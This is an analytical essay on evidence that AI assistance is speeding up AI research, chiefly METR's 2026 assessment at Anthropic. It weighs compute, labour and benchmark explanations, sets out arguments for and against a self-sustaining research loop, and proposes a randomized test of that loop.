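The most detailed evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests.

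Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On the chess rating lists, detecting a doubling of the yearly gain would have taken about eight years of data on each side of the change. One year was enough for this index because it is much less erratic than chess ratings were.

The statistical interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the released models alone could fit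 a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

AI progress had also sped up before AI wrote much of anyone's code. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude's share of Anthropic's code was still in the low single digits. More frequent model releases could explain part of such a change, but Epoch AI's main conclusions held in a separate analysis that filled in the gaps between releases. The change roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

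The pace of progress can therefore nearly double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. METR's comparison period begins around the time of the 2024 shift, so METR measured a further acceleration. The 2024 shift can't fully explain that acceleration, but a second shift like it might.

### More chips, money and staff

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

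Growth in staff or spending does not by itself explain why progress sped up. In the Jones equation, effort that grows at a steady rate sustains progress at a steady rate, so faster progress requires effort to grow faster too. Spending has risen enormously, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are using a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This helps explain the speed-up only if spending on research began to grow faster than before.

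Computing power for experiments is the most serious candidate. It is separate from the computing that trains the final model, which is what METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

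If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

Whether the extra computing counts as part of the feedback loop depends on which loop is being tested. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the purchase, much as the results of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, helped persuade IBM to pay for faster hardware. But that loop also depends on investors and chip factories keeping up. A software-only explosion would have to continue on existing chips, so a year in which computing for experiments grew quickly is poor evidence about whether it could.

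A single model can also distort the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the jump in spring 2026, includes luck, a lab catching up, an unusually large training run and more productive researchers among the possible explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A one-off increase in size brings forward progress that would have come later, so growth should slow afterwards. METR's later data make it less likely that such an increase fully explains the jump.

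Outsiders have trouble separating the effects of better software from those of more computing. Epoch AI's analysis of AI benchmarks found that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction, based on the most efficient model to reach each level rather than on frontier models. The estimates range from about 2.6 to 5.9 doublings of efficiency a year. This difference between methods is larger than the acceleration METR found, so a change in method could easily be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

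In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the computing used to train recent models by more than they did for older ones, they also underestimated software progress. For example, if the estimate was correct at the start of a year but twice the true figure at the end, a measured sixfold gain in efficiency would really have been twelvefold.

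Kaplan's statement makes a software loop more plausible, because it means most recent progress came from the kind of work that AI systems now help with. We can't tell from it how much of that work those systems did. Kaplan also thinks computing may still be the most important resource for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's argument about experiments.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

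If AI assistance did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Capability grows through better software and through larger training runs. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference:

required software speed-up = 2 + (growth from computing / growth from software)

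If computing used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as software, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the overall speed-up is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10-fold. Anthropic employees informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up from the company's internal models.

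That agreement is weaker than it looks, because other estimates of the required speed-up differ widely. Anthropic had earlier said that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Employees were reporting a fourfold gain at the time, which implies a requirement of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the requirement at about fivefold. Because these estimates differ by a factor of eight, even a perfect measurement of how much faster researchers work would leave the effect on progress uncertain.

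### Can the loop keep going?

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper makes the case that it could. To show how large a workforce of AI researchers could become, the paper starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours, so

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researcher-days of work each day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it leaves no computing for experiments or customers.

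The paper also considers today's labs with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers working at a tenth of the speed. It argues that progress would surely drop a great deal, so adding researchers should help a great deal too. But when experiments are scarce, losing researchers hurts progress more than adding them helps. In the formula used earlier for combining labour and computing, with σ at 0.83, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort 3.6-fold, while a tenfold increase raises it only 2.8-fold. The argument still works for a tenfold increase, but it gets weaker with each further increase in labour.

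Tasks that AI can't do and processes that take time could also slow the loop, but the paper finds little direct evidence about either. Training runs can take three months or more, though developers can improve a trained model repeatedly without starting again. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Because their evidence on several of these limits is indirect, their conclusion is a better reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously than to expect one by a particular date.

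The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave the opposing case in 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that AlphaGo became far stronger than any person because a board game is a closed world with a clear result, while AI research is open-ended. Much of the research consists of looking through data, building intuitions and trying things that researchers would not have found by following a score. When Lambert and colleagues built a model called Tülu 3, a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find rather than something anyone could have reached through steady improvement. He also expects each change to matter less as AI systems gain search tools, memory and other parts.

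Nearly all the successes above fit Lambert's distinction. Training code can be scored by its running time, and people had written the score for the agents' research problem. But large numbers of cheap experiments also produce lucky finds, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A reader pointed out to Lambert that forecasts of the largest speed-ups assume AI systems that beat people at the whole job, including the messy data work. The disagreement is then about how soon AI can do the data work, and how much the rest of the job can speed up before it can.

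Lambert also warned that benchmarks mislead because labs treat them as training goals and pay for data that closely resembles them. This matters for METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. His third objection was that labs would not give scarce computing to automated researchers. That objection has weakened because AI agents now do a growing share of the research, though they still need scarce computing to do it.

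He predicted a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's central estimate counts against that, but he could still be right if the true figure is closer to 1.1, the bottom of METR's range.

### What the test still lacks

AI research clearly produces models that do some of the research, and their contribution now seems large enough to detect. The models' abilities also have plenty of room to grow, but they often outgrow the tests used to measure them. Anthropic reports that in two years, models went from solving a few percent of the problems on one standard programming test to solving nearly all of them. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Progress can therefore appear to slow because the tests can't measure further gains, even when the field is far from its ceiling.

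The record of rounds is too short. One year at a higher average pace could mean that each generation of AI is adding to the speed of the next, or that researchers received one large boost that is already wearing off. The Jones equation gives a way to tell these apart. Suppose a single boost doubles the pace of software progress, while other effort keeps growing as before. With efficiency growing sixfold a year beforehand and β close to 1, as in the AI estimates discussed earlier, the pace after t years relative to the old one is

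1 / (1 − ½e^(−1.8t))

The pace falls to 1.25 times its pre-boost rate after six months and 1.09 times after a year, because the faster progress uses up ideas. The average for the year is 1.34, below the bottom of METR's 95% interval, but a boost that quadrupled the pace at first would average 1.7, well within it. The comparison is rough because METR's index also includes gains from computing. A yearly average can't distinguish a fading boost from a loop that keeps adding speed, but monthly figures could.

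The labs have separate records, but most of them are not public. Chan and colleagues call for companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. They also ask for the share of contributions that come from AI and for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. With those figures, researchers could estimate r for the labs themselves instead of relying on estimates that use author counts from published papers.

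Some of this has started to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. These curves are useful because they don't depend on a changing set of tests. But they would miss much of an acceleration that came from reinforcement learning, as the one in 2024 may have.

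Advance predictions have improved too, though people can still disagree about whether they came true. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said in early November that it might do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an earlier warning threshold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. For a real test, both sides would also have to say what pace they expect next if the loop is weak, and agree on who measures it.

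No lab has reported changing the feedback loop from outside, as Fermi did when he put a cadmium strip back into the pile. METR's pilot shows how such a test might work. When a lab finishes a stronger internal model, it could give the model to a random half of its research teams and make the others wait two months. Both halves would keep the same staff and computing power for experiments. The lab would then compare how much each half improved training efficiency, using tests fixed in advance and scored by people who didn't know which teams had the new model. Repeating this over several generations of models would show whether each one adds more to research than the last. But half the teams would miss out on two months of faster work, a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.
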